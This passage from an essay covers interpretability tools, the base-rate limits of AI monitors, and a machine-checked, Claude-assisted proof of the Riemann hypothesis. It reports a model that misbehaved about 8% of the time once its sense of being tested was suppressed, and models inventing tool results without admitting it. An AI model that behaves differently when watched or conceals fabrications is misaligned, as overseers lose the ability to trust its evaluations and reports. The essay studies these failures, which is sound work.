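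Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true statements and penalised false ones for fifty extra rounds of training, which made the checkable statements substantially more accurate. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. They also found that some abilities, such as naming a technique the model might be using in a maths problem, decline with longer training even though the rebuilt activations keep getting closer to the originals.

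An auditor mostly wants statements about what the model intends or suspects, which can't be checked against the text. Making the checkable statements more accurate may also make these more accurate, but researchers can measure this directly only in models with planted secrets.

Describing every token of a long conversation also takes too much computation, so one can average the activations over a stretch of text and describe the average instead. In the Taboo game, this made the secret word harder to recover, because the descriptions mention it mainly at the start of the model's reply. Something that appears at only one token out of 64 makes up a 64th of the average. Averaging helped when Bazzani and Mossing gave the model clerical tasks with a broken tool and studied the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Signs of the invention ran through the whole invented passage, so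 averaging over the passage strengthened them.

### A change of aims

Tools like these don't explain how a network computes anything, and some leading researchers now accept that. Nanda led the work on the clock-arithmetic network, which produced one of the most complete explanations of a network so far. In a podcast interview, *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said that fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out" and that he saw no realistic way to get the robust guarantees some people want. He also thought the field had already produced results useful for safety.

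His team's 2025 post recommends choosing a concrete task on which a method can visibly fail, trying the simplest methods first, and inventing new ones only when those fall short. Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared its activity on a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction that stood for being tested, and subtracted it. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. They had only a very incomplete understanding of the model, but it was enough to show that the 0% was misleading. (A change of this sort can have side effects, and the post names ruling them out as a core difficulty.)

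The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into features like those in circuit tracing. They measured progress by how closely the features reproduced the activity, but later concluded that they had learned little from this measure. The features had mixed results on practical tasks. The team had predicted that detectors built from readable features would work better on unfamiliar inputs, and this was mostly false. The features were more useful for finding things nobody had been looking for.

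Nanda's team still regard full reverse-engineering as one bet among several, but its defenders think it deserves more than that. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argued that the most important discoveries come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. These positions partly depend on how much time is left before human-level AI arrives. Nanda's team want results within about ten years and give substantial weight to human-level AI arriving in two to five. In that case, a theory that took 30 years would be too late to help.

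Cammarata defends complete explanation more specifically, using InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. When he first studied it, almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense to him. With ordinary improvements to the design, and the same size and training data, he finds that 99% to 100% of them do, and he feels that he mostly understands the network. If large language models turn out to be similar, researchers may have given up on complete explanation too early. But his figures describe how many individual neurons make sense, and an auditor also has to know what thousands of them do together.

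Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how networks work. In December 2026 Lindsey explained that the team now prioritizes research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the output see less of what a model is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems have already caused incidents, including cyberattacks on real people and systems, and investigators want to know what led to them.

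Lindsey says that explaining a model completely has proved difficult, but that translating its activity into text is making good progress. He says Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translations, though he doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The UK's AI Security Institute is similarly cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

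### Ten thousand false alarms

Even a fairly accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms when what it detects is rare. Suppose one conversation in a million is bad, and a monitor catches every bad one but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. In a million conversations, it raises about 10,000 false alarms and one true one, so any given alarm has about a 0.01% chance of being real.

| Harmless conversations that set off an alarm | False alarms for each true one | Chance that an alarm is real |
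|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 50% |

An alarm from the 1% detector multiplies the odds that a conversation is bad by 100, which is worth about 6.6 bits of evidence. Raising odds of one in a million to even odds takes about 20 bits. Alarms from three such detectors would supply that much if the detectors' errors were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because an odd but harmless conversation that sets off one detector is likely to set off the others.

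The detector is still worth having. If checking a conversation takes five minutes, one person working full-time would need about 40 years to check a million conversations, but only about five months to check the 10,000 that set off an alarm.

The same detector's alarms are right far more often when bad records are more common. Suppose one in ten of the records that investigators examine after an incident is bad. Out of 1,000 records, the detector flags all 100 bad ones and only nine of the 900 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten of its alarms are right. Tools that are too unreliable to monitor every conversation may therefore be good enough for the investigations that Lindsey describes.

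Developers also have to measure a detector's error rates. To be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below one in a million, they would have to run it on about three million harmless conversations without a single alarm. Measuring how many bad cases it misses is harder because real ones are rare. Developers have to make their own examples, which may not resemble real cases.

### Typical behaviour and every possible input

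The number of test requests limits what testing can establish about a model. If a million randomly chosen requests produce no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than about three requests in a million. For a system that handles a billion requests a day, that still allows up to about 3,000 failures a day. The estimate applies only while users' requests resemble those in the test.

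A detailed explanation could in principle do better, by showing that nothing in the model would produce the failure, but it would have to be nearly complete. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between researchers from when GPT-4 was new, includes an estimate of how complete. Most of a language model's predictive success comes from simple things, such as grammar, that weaker models have also learned. One participant calculated that an explanation covering less than about 98% of GPT-4's performance would describe a model no better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. An explanation covering 90% could then leave out everything that made GPT-4 more worrying. The other participant thought that explaining a few crucial abilities might be enough for many purposes, but he agreed that ruling out deception by listing all of a model's features would require something like 99.9%.

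The arguments from complexity are stronger when the claim is that a model never does something. Such a claim is short, but its shortest proof may have to cover an enormous number of cases. A single input could be the exception, and ruling that out is coNP-complete in general for networks with several layers, as is checking a sufficient reason. Compact proofs do cover every input, but so far only for very small networks.

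Some guarantees about a model don't require understanding its network. A model with no connection to a bank's payment system can't transfer money, whatever it computes, and an engineer can confirm this by checking what the model is connected to. That check doesn't help if the model's job is to make payments, because the engineer then has to know which payments it would make.

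## A proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no one has read

A computer-checked proof can also guarantee a result without anyone understanding the system that found it. The most famous example so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that every point at which the zeta function equals zero lies on a single line in the complex plane, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and the hypothesis implies the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*.

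On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. Fukui (2026) reports in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* that Alpöge did not publish a paper because he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument and thought it wrong to post an enormous document that nobody could read.

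The next day the communities of Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted it. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

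### The twenty lines people had to read

A checker can confirm that the code proves a formal statement, but people have to read the statement to judge whether it correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* puts the formal statements of everything Alpöge proved, including a more general version of the hypothesis, at a little over twenty lines.

Small details in such a statement matter. The zeta function has no value at the point 1, but Lean assigns one anyway because it requires every function to have a value everywhere. Fukui recounts that an early version of the formal hypothesis depended on this arbitrary value. If it had been zero, the point 1 would have counted as a zero off the line, and the formal hypothesis would have been false merely because of Lean's convention. The value turned out to be about −0.98, and the current statement excludes the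 point explicitly. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described Mathlib's statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

Once people trust that a theorem is true, they can use it without understanding its proof. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...". All of these results now hold unconditionally.

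Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, would apply the same approach to AI systems that do consequential reasoning by requiring them to state their decisive claims in a form that a machine can check. Park acknowledges that a valid proof can rest on false premises or answer a badly specified question. The requirement would also leave out many decisions. For example, a machine couldn't check whether a loan decision is right, because nobody has a formal statement of what makes one right.

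### Sixty thousand pages and a rival manuscript

A written-out version of the proof runs to 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). Early reports said more than 250,000, but Alpöge said on X three days after the release that this figure had been a joke. He had made the document long on purpose, since he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, and wrote "I bet most is unnecessary in the end".

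Alessandro Masullo, who had been working on a separate proof without AI, released a 940-page manuscript at about the same time. He said it was far from ready, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). About ninety people then translated it into Lean with the help of AI agents. According to *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), they found 293 statements that were false as printed and showed that the whole argument rests on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The manuscript therefore does not prove the hypothesis.

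Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, had a similar experience with his own 60-page paper, which argued that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. Translating the argument into Lean forced him to write down an assumption he had made without noticing. He had treated an expression that is not the square of a polynomial as if its values could never be square numbers. But t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, and at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square number. Both manuscripts were readable but incorrect, and formal checking helped people see exactly what was missing.

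### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Volunteers first tried to shorten Alpöge's proof by deleting code that the final theorems did not use. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that this could remove at most about 8%, and that the trimmed version never compiled. The final argument accounts for 6.6% of the proof. The rest builds the tools that argument needs, many of them from established theories that Mathlib did not yet contain.

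On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a much shorter proof of the same theorems. *Pruned or Rewritten?* (2026) quotes the accompanying notice, which calls the proof "a rewriting" of the original. The proof has two editions, one compact and one meant for people to read. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the compact edition passed every check the next day.

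The table estimates how long one person would need to read each version at five seconds a line, working 40 hours a week. The line counts for the two shorter versions exclude comments and blank lines.

| Version | Lines | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's original | 17,374,215 | 24,100 hours, or about 12 years |
| Sernau's readable edition | about 300,000 | 420 hours, or about 10 weeks |
| Sernau's compact edition | about 76,000 | 106 hours, or less than 3 weeks |

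Five seconds is enough to read a line but often not to understand it, so these times are minimums. The readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one because its structure is clearer, and it also comes with reading guides. As with the sparse networks that OpenAI trained, the shortest version is not the easiest to follow.

Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, assuming that the original corresponds to 250,000. With Alpöge's corrected figure of 60,000, the same calculation gives about 310 pages. Both estimates are rough, but 310 pages is a normal length for a mathematics book.

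### What people can already explain

Mathematicians can already describe the overall route of the proof. Bartosz Naskręcki's *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into three steps:

1. Take a certain weighted sum over the primes up to x and subtract its expected value. Show that what remains stays below roughly √x throughout some very late stretches of the number line. Each stretch runs from a number Y to Y^(3/2), so one that starts at 10,000 ends at 1,000,000.
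2. Show that a zero to the right of Riemann's line would make the sum behave in a way that this limit rules out. There are therefore no zeros to the right.
3. Use a known symmetry of the zeta function, which pairs each zero on the right with one on the left. There are therefore no zeros on the left either.

The second and third steps use well-understood methods, and checkers have verified them separately, assuming the first step holds. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step, which uses chains of about √x theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. According to Fukui, Alpöge credits Claude with choosing that length.

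Nobody has yet written out the first step in full for human readers. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with three AI systems, reduces it to thirteen hypotheses in classical language but does not prove them. McBurnett lists a 45-page outline of the shortened proof, also by Rubinstein, and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola that identifies the steps it assumes without proof. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) gave a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, but it leaves the crucial arithmetic bound unproved.

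After less than two weeks, people had a correct outline of the proof and knew which part they could not explain. They knew much more than that the theorem is true, but they did not yet know why the limit in the first step holds.

### A long proof with a short description

The length of a proof says little about its Kolmogorov complexity. In principle, a short program could find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as follows:

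1. Go through all possible texts in order of length, starting with the shortest.
2. Run a proof checker on each one.
3. Print the first text that the checker accepts as a proof of the hypothesis, then stop.

The program is certain to stop, because a valid proof exists. It contains only the statement, the checker and a short loop. If S is the statement and p is the first proof the program finds, then

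K(p) ≤ K(S) + c,

where c covers the checker and the loop. The limit is the same whether the proof has a hundred lines or a hundred trillion.

The Riemann hypothesis can be stated very briefly. Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that it is equivalent to the claim that, for every positive whole number n, the divisors of n add up to at most H + e^H × ln H, where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For n = 12, the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 add up to 28, and the bound is about 28.3.

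High Kolmogorov complexity therefore can't be what makes such a proof unreadable. Yampolskiy treats explanations as proofs, but even if every explanation were a proof, counting incompressible strings would not show that any explanation was too complex to read. The short description doesn't help a reader, because recovering the proof from it requires a search that could never finish in practice. With 100 different characters, there are 10^4000 possible texts of 2,000 characters, which is about one page. A proof found this way probably has enormous logical depth.

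Sernau's proof is shorter than Alpöge's text, so Alpöge's is not the first valid proof in this list. Alpöge's text may also have higher complexity than the first valid proof, because it contains arbitrary choices, such as the names of intermediate results. A reader can ignore most of these choices.

The theory does give a different reason for concern, which is that some short theorems have only very long proofs. Suppose a general formula took the length of a provable statement and gave a maximum length for its shortest proof. A program could then decide whether any statement had a proof by checking every text up to that length. No program can decide this for every statement of arithmetic, so no such formula exists. Some short theorems therefore have no proof that anyone could read in a lifetime, and a superintelligence could not shorten their proofs to a readable length without adopting new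 axioms. The Riemann hypothesis isn't one of these theorems, because the compact edition of its proof takes less than three weeks to read.

### Proofs too long to survey

Mathematicians argued about unreadable proofs long before AI systems wrote any. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to a finite list of configurations and used a computer to check them because no person could check them by hand.

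The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that mathematicians could not survey the computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem, meaning that they could not check it all themselves. He argued that accepting it brought an empirical element into mathematics, since people were relying on a computer run much as a physicist relies on an experiment.

Later work answered part of the objection. Fukui describes how, in 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the four-colour theorem that a general-purpose proof checker could verify. People no longer had to trust a program written for this one problem, but they still had to trust the checker and the computer, so the empirical element Tymoczko identified became much smaller without disappearing.

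Appel and Haken had designed their argument themselves and left only the checking of cases to the machine. Alpöge guided Claude towards a strategy but, by his own account, had not mastered the argument when he released the proof. People may eventually learn the new proof, though, because it rests on a connected argument, while a long list of separate cases may have no deeper explanation.

### Whether an unread proof is enough

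The Lean and Mathlib communities used mathematician Kevin Buzzard's four criteria to certify the proof. According to McBurnett, Buzzard said a few days after the proof's release, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof that no one has read lacks the most important part, because a proof should be something people can understand, share and learn from. They consider proofs special because anyone can in principle check them without taking another person's word for it.

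A checked Lean file partly meets that standard. Anyone with a suitable computer can run the checker, and the result does not depend on Alpöge's reputation. Some accepted human proofs are also too long for one reader. The original classification of the finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of symmetry, is spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors. Fukui notes that no referee read all of it. De Toffoli and Duede could reply that somebody understood each part of the classification, which nobody could yet say of Alpöge's first step.

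But their definition has the odd consequence that the theorem will have no proof until someone publishes a clear account, even though that account would leave mathematicians hardly more certain of it. It seems simpler to say that the hypothesis is proved but not yet fully explained.

The mathematician Terence Tao had called for more work on such explanations before the proof appeared. In his 2026 lecture *Mathematics in the age of AI*, which McBurnett quotes, he argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for "proof digestion". This includes explaining a result, checking it and finding "its right proof rather than its first proof". He thought AI systems had a mixed record at explaining mathematics because they tended to dwell on trivial points and rush past the interesting ones.

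Mathematicians also disagree about how much they can learn from this proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities expect explanations of its "new ideas", and Fukui wants to know why the chains of theta lifts work, so that people can use them on other problems. Zador is less impressed. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, he compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search of the chess computer Deep Blue and reports that the proof apparently needed no new kind of mathematics.

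Zador's own figures leave room for new ideas, though. He sorted the steps of five formal proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. Alpöge's proof drew on the equivalent of 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29% of the links between its steps joined two different fields. Tao had said in March that a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. The proof may contain the second. (Zador, who is not a mathematician, warns that a program did the sorting automatically.)

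Fukui also claims that a method cannot be applied to a new problem until someone understands why it works. McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom had extended the method to a broader form of the hypothesis for whole families of number systems, assuming three published theorems. Nobody had written a complete explanation of the original proof by then, which casts some doubt on Fukui's claim.

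### What makes a machine's proof readable

Some other AI-written proofs have been much easier for people to understand. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Park reports that nine mathematicians published a paper that same day verifying the argument and restating it in ordinary mathematical language.

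One likely reason is that a disproof needs only counterexamples. The model could use any arrangements of points that broke Erdős's proposed limit, including ones that were easy to analyse, whereas a proof of the Riemann hypothesis has to deal with the zeta function itself.

The length of a paper also depends on what its readers already know. Park describes how the disproof relies on a century of work in number theory, which a paper can cite. One team managed to put the disproof into Lean only by assuming the two deepest results from that work. Most of the tools Alpöge's code needed were missing from Mathlib, and building them accounts for much of its length. An expert who already knew the underlying theories would have far less to read.

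The remaining difference is whether anyone tries to make the result readable. A checker accepts a bloated proof as readily as an elegant one, so a search that stops at the first accepted proof doesn't select for clarity. Alpöge expected others to simplify his proof quickly, and Sernau's team, also using Claude, cut it to less than a hundredth of its length in five days.
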